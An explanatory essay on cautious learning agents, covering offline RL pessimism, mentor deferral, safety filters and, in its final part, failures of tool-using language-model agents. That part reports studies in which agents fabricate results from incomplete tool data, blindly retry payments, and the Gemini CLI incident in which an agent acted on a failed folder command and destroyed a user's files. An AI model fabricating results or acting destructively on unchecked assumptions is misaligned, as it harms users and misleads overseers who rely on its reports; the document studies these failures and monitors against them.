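Agents trained on the expert half-cheetah log still ran at expert level with zero or negated rewards. The log contained only running, so standing still was unfamiliar, and pessimism about unfamiliar actions kept the agents running.

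If a pessimistic agent controls a boiler and its log comes from a house where the heating ran every winter night, it has no data on switching the heating off. It gives that action a low value and keeps heating even when the house is empty. With a log from a family that usually turned the heating off at night, the same algorithm would turn it off. Pessimism keeps an agent close to the recorded behavior, so it reduces activity only if that behavior was restrained.

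Li and colleagues used this to make agents safer. They deleted every recorded step that violated a safety rule and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The resulting agents did about as well as agents trained with specialized safety methods and mostly had few violations, except in tasks that involved moving in a circle.

A bad log has the opposite effect. If every doctor in the records prescribed an unnecessary drug, the agent has no evidence about patients who went without it and will prescribe it too. Li and colleagues warn that even correct rewards may not lead to the right behavior if the log is badly biased. The margin may not prevent this, because it depends on how often an action appears in the log, and a bad habit can appear thousands of times.

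### When pessimism is too timid

Ni and colleagues illustrate a drawback of pessimism with two actions, only one of which appears in the log. The recorded action gives a reward of 1 half of the time and otherwise nothing. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty chooses it forever, even if the other action would give the reward every time. Their alternative is a Bayesian agent, which considers many models that fit the log and maximizes its average reward across them. Over 100 choices, this agent briefly tried the unrecorded action and then settled on the better of the two. For example, if an agent tries the unrecorded action ten times and finds that it gives the reward 90% of the time, it can expect a total of about 90, compared with 50 from the recorded action alone. If the unrecorded action gives the reward only 10% of the time, the agent can expect to lose 4 by trying it.

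This agent has an advantage because it sees rewards after deployment. Without that feedback, it could only choose the action with the higher average across its models, though it might still choose differently from a pessimist. Suppose an agent starts with a guess of 0.5 for every action and gives this guess the weight of five trials. Its estimate for B in the earlier example is then 0.63, so it chooses B over A. With a weight of ten trials, the estimate falls to 0.59 and the agent chooses A. Lack of feedback is a reason to stop adding the margin, but it isn't enough reason to subtract it. Subtracting it makes sense if a bad result matters more than an equally large missed gain, or if the agent has no starting guess it can trust.

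Ni and colleagues turned the Bayesian idea into a practical method, NEUBAY. It was among the best on 5 of 7 medium-quality logs with fairly broad coverage, but on only 3 of 15 logs with narrow coverage. Adding a small penalty for uncertainty raised its average score on the locomotion logs only from 80.1 to 80.4, and a penalty 25 times larger reduced it to 57.4. But on one hopper log, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY already includes some caution, since it stops simulating a future once its models' predictions differ too much.

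How an agent distributes its pessimism can matter more than the total amount. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) proves this for a class of tasks with symmetries. An agent can generalize perfectly even with very strong pessimism if its penalties follow the symmetry, while a mild penalty that breaks the symmetry can make it perform arbitrarily worse. For example, if a robot has to work in two rooms that are mirror images, a left turn in one should get the same penalty as a right turn in the other, even if the log contains many more left turns. One way to achieve this is to add mirrored copies of the recordings.

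### When training continues online

Once the agent can act and see its rewards, trying B may become worthwhile, depending on how many choices remain. Suppose A is worth 0.6, B is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.8, and ten trials are enough to tell which. Without feedback, A is the better choice because B is worth only 0.55 on average. With feedback, the agent loses a total of 3 over the ten trials if B is bad, but gains 0.2 on every remaining choice, including the trials, if B is good. Testing B therefore has the higher expected reward if more than 15 choices remain.

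Neural networks make it harder to move from training on past records to training online. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) reports that continuing to train online with IQL made policies worse in most of the simulated locomotion environments. In a longer run in the hopper environment, performance dropped sharply, then recovered, and after a million steps it was better than at the start.

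Pessimistic value estimates can cause such a drop. Suppose the recorded action is worth 60, but offline training has set its estimated value at 20. The agent tries another action, finds it is worth 30, and switches to it. Its reward falls from 60 to 30 until further trials correct the old estimate. Less pessimistic estimates like Kim and Oh's should reduce this problem, and they report that their method also helps when training continues online. IQL has no explicit penalty, so its drop may have a different cause.

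In a hospital, even a temporary drop in performance could mean worse treatment for many patients. A more careful way to use the new feedback is to train several policies offline and use real results only to choose which one to keep. Jackson and colleagues found that even this can go wrong at first. Some of their hopper policies had a lower average score than the better policies but a higher best score. As each policy was tested once, with noisy results, the chance of choosing one of these inferior policies rose.

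All these calculations assume the agent can recover from a bad trial. If it can't, it may be better to ask a mentor before trying an unfamiliar action.

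## Learners for which one mistake is final

Learning by trial works only if the learner survives its errors. When an agent trained on past records goes online and tries a bad action, it loses some reward and then corrects its estimate of that action's value. But when a robot drives off a ledge, its own action cuts off all further measurements and rewards, so it learns nothing from the fall.

Most theory of learning by trial and error leaves out final mistakes. Liaw and Plaut (2025) explain in *Learning When Not to Learn* that the usual proofs assume that rewards have a lower limit, that the agent can reach any state from any other, or that the environment resets after each attempt. Under such assumptions, the agent can try everything because it can make up for any loss later.

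### Why thorough exploration ends badly

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped these assumptions. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected reward approaches the best it can still get from its current position. This standard is weak, since even an agent in an inescapable trap can meet it. But the paper proves that if the environment keeps offering chances of destruction, an agent that meets the standard will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or become incapacitated, meaning that it no longer has any recognizable way to destroy itself. A robot bolted to the floor of an empty room might be in that condition.

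Suppose the agent tries some course of action ten times and then never again. One possible environment matches everything the agent has observed but gives the highest reward forever after the eleventh try. The agent would never find this out, so its reward in that environment would stay below the best available. To meet the standard, it has to keep trying every course of action for as long as the opportunity recurs. If one of them has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

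An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the standard, and a Bayesian agent can do so by deciding that another try isn't worth the loss. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5. The other earns nothing until an unknown date and 1 after that, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that the date will never come. Each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the date will never come rises to 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent stops exploring for good.

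This agent may miss a better reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given their theorem. But it is only as safe as its starting beliefs. If it starts out believing that ledges are probably harmless, it may still drive off one.

### A limit on expected cost

Safe reinforcement learning usually counts harm separately from reward. Each step produces a reward r and a cost c, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the agent has to

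maximize E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d,

where E is the expected value, the sums run over a whole task and d is a limit that the designer sets. The technical name for this is a constrained Markov decision process. The limit applies to an average, so with d = 0.01 a robot may still crash in one task out of a hundred. That may be fine for scratches but not for deaths.

A common training method maximizes r − λc, where r is the reward, c is a cost such as collisions, and λ is the weight on that cost. The method raises λ while the measured cost is above a limit and lowers it while the cost is below. If the collision sensor fails and the software records missing costs as zero, λ falls and the agent learns to drive as if collisions didn't matter. Freezing λ prevents this, but the agent still can't learn whether a new action causes collisions, because harmless and harmful actions now produce the same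 cost data.

Nobody can check a robot's policy with data collected without feedback. To show with 95% confidence that the robot collides in fewer than one task in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 tasks without a collision, and tasks run without a working collision sensor don't count. Earlier tests remain good evidence only while the policy and the robot's surroundings stay the same.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) cites two algorithms that provably respect unknown safety limits while they learn. Both observe the costs, start with a policy that satisfies the limits with room to spare, and get periodic resets. Of these three, a robot that has lost its cost signal in the field has at most the safe starting policy, which it can use as a fallback.

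### Keeping a way back

A safety filter checks each action before the system takes it. It allows the action only if a backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterward, whatever the remaining uncertainty. Otherwise the system follows the backup.

Suppose a robot is moving at 4 m/s towards a wall 10 metres away, and its plan is to hold that speed for one more second before braking. Its brakes slow it by between 1 and 2 m/s every second, but the exact figure is unknown. In the worst case it would travel 4 metres before braking and another 8 while stopping, 12 in total, so the filter blocks the plan. If a brake test elsewhere had shown that the brakes slow it by at least 1.6 m/s every second, the robot would need at most 9 metres and could continue. The filter makes the robot act less because its braking strength is uncertain, so a safe test can let it do more later.

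Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, built such tests into a filter for a simulated drone with unknown air drag. The planner first computes a backup path to the goal. Around it lies a tube that contains the drone's actual path for every drag value still possible and every disturbance up to a known limit. The planner then generates test maneuvers of different lengths, each of which must rejoin the backup path, and computes a tube for each. It rejects any maneuver whose tube leaves the safe area or whose extra cost would break the mission's budget. From the rest, it picks the one with the highest score

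e^(−λT) · Δw,

where T is the maneuver's length, Δw is the predicted narrowing of the range of drag values, and λ here sets how strongly the planner prefers quick results. If no maneuver qualifies, the drone follows the backup. After each stretch of flight, it uses its measurements to narrow the range and plans again.

In the first test, a six-second maneuver helped narrow the range by 88%, and the mission's cost was 82.5% of the baseline, a mission flown with the original range throughout. In the second, the drone had two unknown drag coefficients and flew in a narrow corridor, where the filter rejected many maneuvers. The ranges narrowed by 34% and 89%, and the cost was 81.3% of the baseline. The baseline drone never learned from its measurements, so these figures don't show how much of the reduction came from deliberate testing.

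*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor, Dual-gatekeeper, whose results do allow that comparison. The table covers the first of three drone courses and a simulated racing car with unknown tire grip. It gives each cost as a percentage of the cost without learning.

| Method | Drone: arrival | Drone: cost | Car: lap time | Car: cost |
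|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 18.7 s | 100 | 244.9 s | 100 |
| Learning from ordinary movement | 10.8 s | 70.9 | 77.1 s | 14.9 |
| Constant reward for information | 14.0 s | 91.3 | 77.9 s | 15.3 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 10.0 s | 64.1 | 76.4 s | 14.5 |

Most of the saving came from learning during ordinary movement. Deliberate tests added about seven percentage points on this drone course, but only about 0.5 and 1 on the other two courses and 0.3 on the race track. Testing too much was worse than running no deliberate tests. The car with a constant reward for information spent 71 seconds of its lap on informative driving, compared with 10.5 seconds for Dual-gatekeeper.

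The drone's safety guarantee holds for every drag value and disturbance within the assumed bounds, but the car's only limits each plan's chance of failure to a chosen tolerance. For each candidate plan, the software simulates 1,000 drives with random grip and disturbances. In one test on a slippery road, 22 of the 1,000 drives failed, which put the failure rate below 4.1% with high confidence. The software would accept this plan with a tolerance of 5% but not with 1%. The car exceeded its tire-force limit when run with tolerances of 5% and 10%, but with 1% it stayed within the limit throughout the eight-second test. The real grip was at the bottom of the range still possible, so averaging the failure rate over the whole range probably understated the danger. The guarantee also applies to only one plan at a time. If 50 successive plans each had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance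 that none would fail is only about 8%.

### How long a robot can act blind

Both versions of gatekeeper assume the robot measures its state perfectly. If the position sensor fails, a test maneuver only uses up room the robot needs.

The tube idea still helps because it gives a time limit. Suppose a robot has 6 metres to spare on every side of its planned path, and without its sensor its position error can grow by 0.5 metres a second. It can follow the path for 6 / 0.5 = 12 seconds before it might hit something. If its last reading could already have been wrong by 1 metre, it has only 10 seconds.

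The robot must also complete its fallback within this time. If it needs 4 seconds to stop, and its error keeps growing until it stands still, it must start braking no later than 8 seconds into the 12. Once stopped, a wheeled robot can wait indefinitely, because its position error no longer grows. A drone that hovers without a position sensor keeps drifting, so it has to land before the time runs out.

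Going slower doesn't always help. If the error comes from wheel slip and grows with distance, halving the speed from 2 m/s to 1 m/s doubles the robot's available time from 12 to 24 seconds, but it still covers 24 metres. If the error comes from wind and grows with time, the slower robot still has 12 seconds and covers only 12 metres. In the second case, a robot that could regain its signal by leaving a tunnel 16 metres ahead should stay at 2 m/s, because it gets out after 8 seconds, just in time to brake if the signal doesn't return.

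More room helps much less when the system is unstable. If the error starts at 0.5 metres and doubles every two seconds, it reaches 6 metres after about 7 seconds. Doubling the room to 12 metres adds only two seconds.

### Letting a mentor explore

A filter needs a model that puts an upper limit on how bad an action can be. Without one, the agent can't tell whether an untried action would be wonderful or fatal. A mentor, such as a surgeon supervising a surgical robot, can tell the agent, so it doesn't have to try the action to find out.

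Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor. It always observes rewards, and it observes the mentor's actions when it defers. The more it expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to defer. Its initial beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of deferring falls to zero in the long run. Its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. These guarantees assume that Mentee's initial hypotheses include the real environment and the mentor's policy.

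The researchers tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with rewards and inescapable traps. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps and earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts for itself, it maximizes expected reward, and a wrong generalization could still destroy it.

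*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020) describes how Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent chooses between acting and deferring to a mentor. The agent keeps its most probable world models, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. It values each plan at the lowest reward that any of these models predicts and picks the plan with the highest value. Then it estimates the reward the mentor would earn, using one world model and one mentor model, each sampled according to its probability. It defers if this estimate exceeds the value of its own plan by more than a positive random amount.

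For example, suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and predict rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for the agent's best plan. The mentor would earn 0.5 in any of them. With β at 0.8, the agent keeps the first two models, values its plan at 0.8 and acts. With β at 0.95, it keeps all three, values the plan at 0.1 and defers to the mentor unless the random amount is large.

Like Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. It also has a safety guarantee for any event up to a chosen level of computational complexity. With a suitable set of models and a high enough β, the agent will, with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, never take an action that immediately causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designer only has to set an upper limit on the disaster's complexity, without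 defining the disaster itself.

The guarantee's main assumption is that the agent's models include the true environment. The guarantee is also limited by the word "immediately", because an action that leads to disaster next year counts as a separate event, which may be too complex for it to cover.

The guarantee can also cover harm from inaction. If the mentor has never let a patient go two hours without insulin, the guarantee can keep the agent from doing so.

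### Avoiding catastrophe without seeing results

Plaut and colleagues' agent gets even less feedback. It observes each situation but never learns how well its actions turn out. If it asks for help, it sees what a mentor does in that situation. It aims to maximize the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. With a 99.99% chance at each of 10,000 steps, that product is only 37%, so a low average risk isn't enough.

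They first prove that if an agent asks its mentor for help on a shrinking fraction of steps, its worst-case chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In the worst case, the possible situations are divided into many sections, each with its own correct action. An answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others, so it has to guess in most of them.

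The problem becomes solvable under two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning, and copying the mentor's action from a similar situation must add only a small risk, at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. The agent learns to predict the mentor's choice, and asks the mentor for help when it has no record of the mentor choosing the predicted action in a similar situation. The agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe then approaches the mentor's, and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

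The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it is useful only if the mentor is almost always safe. The mentor in this setting also answers every question immediately, which Waymo's remote staff could not do during the power cut.

### Abstaining when there is no mentor

Liaw and Plaut replaced the mentor with a safe option. For each input, the agent either commits to an existing policy or abstains, which always earns zero and reveals nothing. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the agent then observes the reward with some noise. Committing is good on the most familiar input, and the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from it. At distance 5 with L = 1, the agent can't lose more than 5 on average.

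An agent that always commits on the first input can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first commitment doesn't help, because the agent has to consider how unfamiliar the input is.

Caution also fails if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, all at distance 1,000, and L is 1. In one world, committing always earns 1, so an agent that always abstains misses out on 1,000. In another, committing even once loses 999. The agent can find out which world it is in only by committing, and one trial can lose about as much as it could ever gain.

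Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only inside a trusted region around familiar inputs, and stops committing wherever the evidence shows that it is harmful. The region is larger for longer tasks, and its size limits the loss from any one mistake. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average loss per step compared with the best policy approaches zero. The bound on this loss worsens exponentially with the number of features that describe an input, so it is most useful when there are few features.

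### Caution learned from disagreement

All these methods build in caution through a mentor, a safe action or a measure of distance. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent could work out for itself which actions are cautious. The agent received rewards in training but none after deployment.

The agent earned 1 for naming a handwritten digit correctly and nothing for naming it wrongly. An eleventh action, "help", always earned 0.25, but nobody told the agent that this action was special. When the pictures changed to clothes, a typical network trained to predict rewards chose "help" for less than 2% of them. Like the later plant-watering robot, the cautious agent planned for the worst of several randomly drawn networks, here 20 at a time. When it planned for one picture at a time, it chose "help" for 89% of the clothes and 68% of handwritten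 letters. Many of the remaining letters, such as "o" and "s", look like digits. When it planned for all the pictures together, it chose "help" for only 29% of the clothes and 3% to 6% of the letters. On familiar digits, it chose "help" less than 2% of the time.

In another version, naming a high digit earned more if it was right but lost more if it was wrong, and help was sometimes unavailable. When help was unavailable, the agent never asked for it and tended to name lower digits instead. In a driving game, the agent had seen obstacles only beside the road. When they appeared on the road, it drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while less cautious agents almost always drove at full speed.

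The method provably approaches the best policy against the worst of the sampled rewards, provided the agent has an accurate model of where its actions lead. This doesn't guarantee safety, because all the networks may be wrong in the same way. The agent also needs enough training to recognize a safe action. When trained on 1% of the digits with slightly noisy rewards, it didn't learn that "help" reliably earned a small reward, and making it more pessimistic didn't make it ask for help more often.

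### Does such an agent ever stop asking?

In a comment on Cohen's post, Rohin Shah objects that a pessimistic agent may be either too weak to rule out every catastrophe or too cautious to be useful. Cohen says it is unclear how useful the agent would be with β high enough to be confident of its safety. He adds that the full agent requires far too much computation to run and that a practical approximation might lose the guarantee.

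The proofs that questions eventually become rare only partly answer this objection, because that can take a very long time. Plaut and colleagues' bound on the fraction of steps where the agent asks a question shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound after a million steps is 10% with one feature and 72% with ten. With ten features, it would take 10⁴² steps to reach 10%. A real agent might ask much less often than this upper limit, as Mentee did in its small grid.

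This approach therefore depends heavily on how the learner measures similarity. A robot that compares camera images pixel by pixel will treat almost every scene as new, while one that compares a few relevant features, such as its speed and the distance to the nearest person, can reuse most of what it has learned. But if the features leave out something important, such as ice on the road, the robot will treat a dangerous situation as familiar and won't ask for help.

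### When nobody answers

Like the household robot whose owner is out, an agent that loses its mentor can still use what it has learned, at least in situations similar to the ones it asked about. In unfamiliar situations it can abstain, if that is safe.

If waiting does limited harm, whether the agent should wait depends on how long the mentor will be away. Suppose each minute of waiting does 1 unit of harm, a catastrophe does 10,000, and the mentor will be back in 30 minutes. Waiting is better than an unfamiliar action if the action has more than a 0.3% chance of causing the catastrophe. If the mentor will be away for ten hours, the threshold rises to 6%. The agent has to estimate that chance without help, and a small error in the estimate can reverse the decision.

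If abstaining can itself be fatal, Liaw and Plaut's guarantee doesn't apply, because it relies on an action that always earns zero. A drone over a crowd can't safely stop flying, and a pump that abstains from giving insulin endangers its user. The agent has to weigh the risk of acting against the risk of abstaining, and it may have little evidence about either.

It is best to prepare for losing the mentor while the mentor is still available. For a drone, the mentor could approve several landing sites before the flight, and a safety filter could allow only routes that keep at least one of them within reach. The drone would have to be able to land there within the time it can fly without a position signal, since the failure that cuts off the mentor may also cut off that signal.

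## Language-model agents whose tools fail or return nothing

A learner that asks a mentor for help can tell when no answer comes. A language-model agent often has more trouble recognizing missing or wrong feedback, because its tools may report an error after an action that worked, or return half of the data as if it were complete. The agent has to find out what its last action did before it can decide whether to act less.

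Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe how these agents work in a loop. The model reasons about what to do next, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. A tool can be anything software can operate, such as a database, a command line or a bank's payment service. The model receives all its state feedback and acknowledgements as text in the tools' replies, so a missing or misleading reply leaves it with a wrong account of the world.

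### A lost confirmation

Suppose an agent sends a $400 payment and the request times out. The network may have lost the request, so no money moved, or it may have lost the bank's confirmation after the payment went through. The agent sees the same error in both cases.

| Next step | If the payment had gone through | If it hadn't |
|---|---|---|
| Send it again | pays twice | pays once |
| Stop | pays once | never pays |
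| Look at the account, then pay if necessary | pays once | pays once |

If the agent always resends, it will repeat requests that had already gone through, and if it always stops, it will leave failed requests undone. Checking the account works in both cases because state feedback can replace a missing acknowledgement, as it did for the controller on a lossy network.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, call a tool atomic if its reply always matches what changed in the world. Real tools can fail to be atomic in four ways. A call can time out after the server has started work on it. A change can take effect but not appear for a while when the data is read. A server can carry out only part of a request and still report success. Another program can change the data after the agent last read it, so a reasonable request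 fails.

The proposed remedy is a layer of software around each tool that checks whether an action succeeded before retrying it. An engineer writes a postcondition, a statement that must be true if the action succeeded. For an invoice, the postcondition is that a row exists with the right invoice number and amount. A check that looked only for a row would accept one with the amount missing. The check only reads data, so the software can safely repeat it. But nobody can derive a postcondition from the tool call alone, so someone has to write one for every kind of task.

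The check can also be wrong for a while. Suppose half of all timeouts follow a payment that went through, and a quarter of those payments don't yet show in the account when the agent checks. If the agent doesn't see the payment, there is still a 20% chance that it went through. Resending is then better only if a missing payment does more than a quarter as much harm as a double one. A customer who gets no welcome message is about as badly off as one who gets two, so an agent facing the same odds with a message should resend it. If the payment is for rent due next week, the agent should wait and check again. Mansoor and colleagues' software pauses before it checks, and doesn't resend if the result is "unknown".

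The second protection is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Switching the boiler on is idempotent, and a key can make a $400 payment idempotent too. The agent attaches a label to its request and uses the same label if it retries. If the server has already carried out a request with that label, it ignores the new one. This works even when the agent can't check the account, but only if the server supports such keys.

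Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the approximate time. This works well if the software resends exactly the same request with the original key. But a language model may word a message slightly differently on its second attempt, which produces a different key, so the server treats the message as new.

### What checking achieved

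The researchers tested their software in a simulator with two office tasks. In the customer task, the agent had to create a customer record, set its status to active and send exactly one welcome message. In the invoice task, it had to fill in a row of a table, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. The simulator injected faults at three levels. At the highest level, the probability was 35% for timeouts and 10% to 25% for the other three faults. Each combination of task, fault level and method got 25 runs, 300 in total.

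At the highest level of the customer task, an agent that retried blindly produced duplicate effects in 72% of runs. Checking first cut this to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 100%. On the invoice task, checking first cut duplicates from 76% to 20%. The blind agent had already reached the right final state in 96% of those runs, so grading only the final state would have shown almost no difference between the two methods.

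The blind agent was instructed to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The experiment therefore shows how much damage blind retries do, but not how often an agent would choose them. If each of three actions has a 35% chance of timing out, about 73% of runs contain at least one timeout. A similar share of runs had duplicates, so the blind agent probably repeated most actions whose confirmation it lost.

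Each cell had 25 runs, so 72% and 20% are 18 runs and 5, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The smaller reductions at the low and medium levels of the customer task, from 20% to zero and from 44% to 16%, narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the paper's text describes the reduction as significant in every setting. All runs used one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, and the researchers wrote the postconditions by hand. Real services also fail in ways that were not simulated, such as expired logins.

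A separate experiment on the customer task compared three versions at the medium fault level. The version that retried without checking succeeded in about 58% of runs. The version that checked and then retried if the action seemed to have failed succeeded in about 72%, and the version that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80%. With fewer than about 200 runs of each version, chance could easily explain the gap between the last two. The result still suggests that most of the benefit comes from not repeating actions that have already succeeded. A retry can repair a real failure, but it also risks a duplicate or a new fault.

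Even the version of the software that never retried had duplicates in about 20% of runs, probably because it reported a failure and the model, still trying to finish its task, made the same call again. Limiting retries inside a tool therefore doesn't prevent the model from repeating the call itself.

The two experiments also seem to have measured success differently. In the separate experiment, the rates of success and duplicates add up to 100% for every version, which suggests that any run with a duplicate counted as a failure. In the main experiment, the checking agent succeeded every time on the customer task but produced duplicates in up to 20% of runs. Mansoor and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute rates.

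### Incomplete data and invented answers

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied tool faults that show the agent something went wrong, such as timeouts, and faults that give no sign. They built a testbed with real files, databases, a command line and a local web server, and wrote 30 tasks with known answers. In each run, software interfered with one chosen tool call. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up on half of the retries. The other faults lasted, so the agent had to find another route to the answer, which every task had, or report that it couldn't get the data.

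Four models completed 2,100 runs with a fault. A run counted as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. Overall, 45.6% of runs ended with a correct answer, 17.3% with a fabrication and 37.1% with an honest failure. The table gives the percentages for six of the nine faults.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
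|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Garbled output | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Not found | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| Database locked | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

In one case of missing data, an agent received only half the rows in a sales table but reported that total revenue "across all rows" was 32,000, when the real total was 48,750. A manager who read that answer would have no reason to doubt it. After a permission error, by contrast, the agent seldom got the answer but usually admitted that it hadn't.

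The 38.3% figure probably understates how often agents fabricate when they receive incomplete data. In 101 of the 324 runs with this fault, the agent never made the targeted call or the fault changed nothing, for example because the reply had only one row. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, the rate among them was about 56%.

Kaynar and colleagues interfered with the same calls in three ways to separate the effect of the content from that of the fault type. Agents fabricated 35.2% of the time when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it refused access. An empty result is harder to interpret than a refusal because it may mean either that nothing matches the query or that something went wrong.

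The researchers call the underlying problem silent ingestion, meaning that the agent immediately accepts bad data and bases its answer on them. In 91% of the runs with an incomplete or garbled reply, the agent repeated the call at most once. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it at most once. These findings contradict the guess that agents invent answers after many failed attempts.

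Those two figures don't show that retrying makes agents more honest. When data are incomplete, agents see no error that would prompt a retry, so these runs mostly fall into the second group and raise its rate. When the fault was a refusal, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs, regardless of how often they retried.

Fabrication also varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, fabricated in 25.9% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated in 19% of runs. When part of the data was missing, even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of runs. The type of fault explained only about 6% of the variation in fabrication, and the model about 4%. All four models tested are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

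### Helping an agent notice

Kaynar and colleagues tried several changes to the agents. The table shows percentages of all faulted runs, except in the last column, which shows percentages of only the runs with missing data.

| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated, data missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45.6 | 17.3 | 38.3 |
| Full monitor | 56.3 | 10.8 | 32.1 |
| Monitor, final checks by code only | 54.7 | 13.4 | 40.7 |
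| Reasoning removed | 45.5 | 25.6 | 52 |
| Instruction to be honest | 44.9 | 13.7 | 40 |

The monitor consists of a second, stronger model and ordinary code. Once an error has appeared, the model reviews each further step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, the code checks whether the answer's main figures appear anywhere in the tools' replies and recalculates totals from the rows the agent received. Finally, the model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task. If the answer fails a check, the agent can revise it once.

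An earlier version asked a model whether the answer looked fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model had no better way to determine the right answer than the agent did, whereas the code compares the answer with what the tools returned.

The improved monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, on top of the agent's own 11 steps. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced fabrications by 6.9 percentage points but reduced correct answers by 5.7 points.

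The monitor helped least with missing data. A shortened table causes no error, so the monitor did not act in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. Code that recalculates a total from half of the rows gets the same wrong total as the agent. Catching this requires information from outside the reply. An agent could query the database for the table's row count and compare it with the number of rows it received. This is a form of probing that changes only what the agent knows.

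The instruction told agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value they hadn't obtained from a tool. It cut fabrications after permission errors from 15% to 6%, but did not reduce them when data were missing. An agent that added up only half the rows had still obtained its numbers from a tool, so it had no indication that it was violating the instruction.

Removing the agents' written reasoning left the share of correct answers unchanged, but increased fabrications for every model and every fault, as invented answers replaced honest failures. The researchers attribute this to the agents losing the chance to note that a result looks incomplete before using it.

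An insulin pump can start its fallback after 20 minutes without a reading. But when a tool returns only half a table, an agent gets no such signal that data is missing, so a rule to be cautious when feedback fails would never take effect.

### A folder that wasn't there

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The agent permanently deleted his files, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI systems. Gupta published his account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, under the name anuraag2601.

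The command to create the folder had failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file to the folder's name instead. The next file then gets the same name and replaces the first. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of Gupta's report, the moves overwrote every file except one, and attempts to undo them failed.

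Slashdot quotes the agent's apology, which states that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently". This explanation fits the damage, but a model's account of its own mistakes is weak evidence, and the word "likely" suggests that the agent never checked. Listing the folder's contents before the first move would have shown whether the folder existed.

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 recorded runs by three models and found four recurring failures, including acting on a guess instead of checking and replacing something missing with a plausible substitute. One of his test tasks closely resembles Gupta's request. The agent has to create two blank files in a folder that doesn't exist, but it isn't told that the folder is missing. It can create the folder first, check whether it exists, or assume that it does and recover when the tool returns an error.

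The third strategy is fine in Roig's test because the tool returns an error, but it destroyed Gupta's files because a misdirected file move apparently looked like a success. An agent that has learned to rely on one tool's error messages may therefore be careless with another tool that doesn't report its failures, and it may have no warning that the tools differ.

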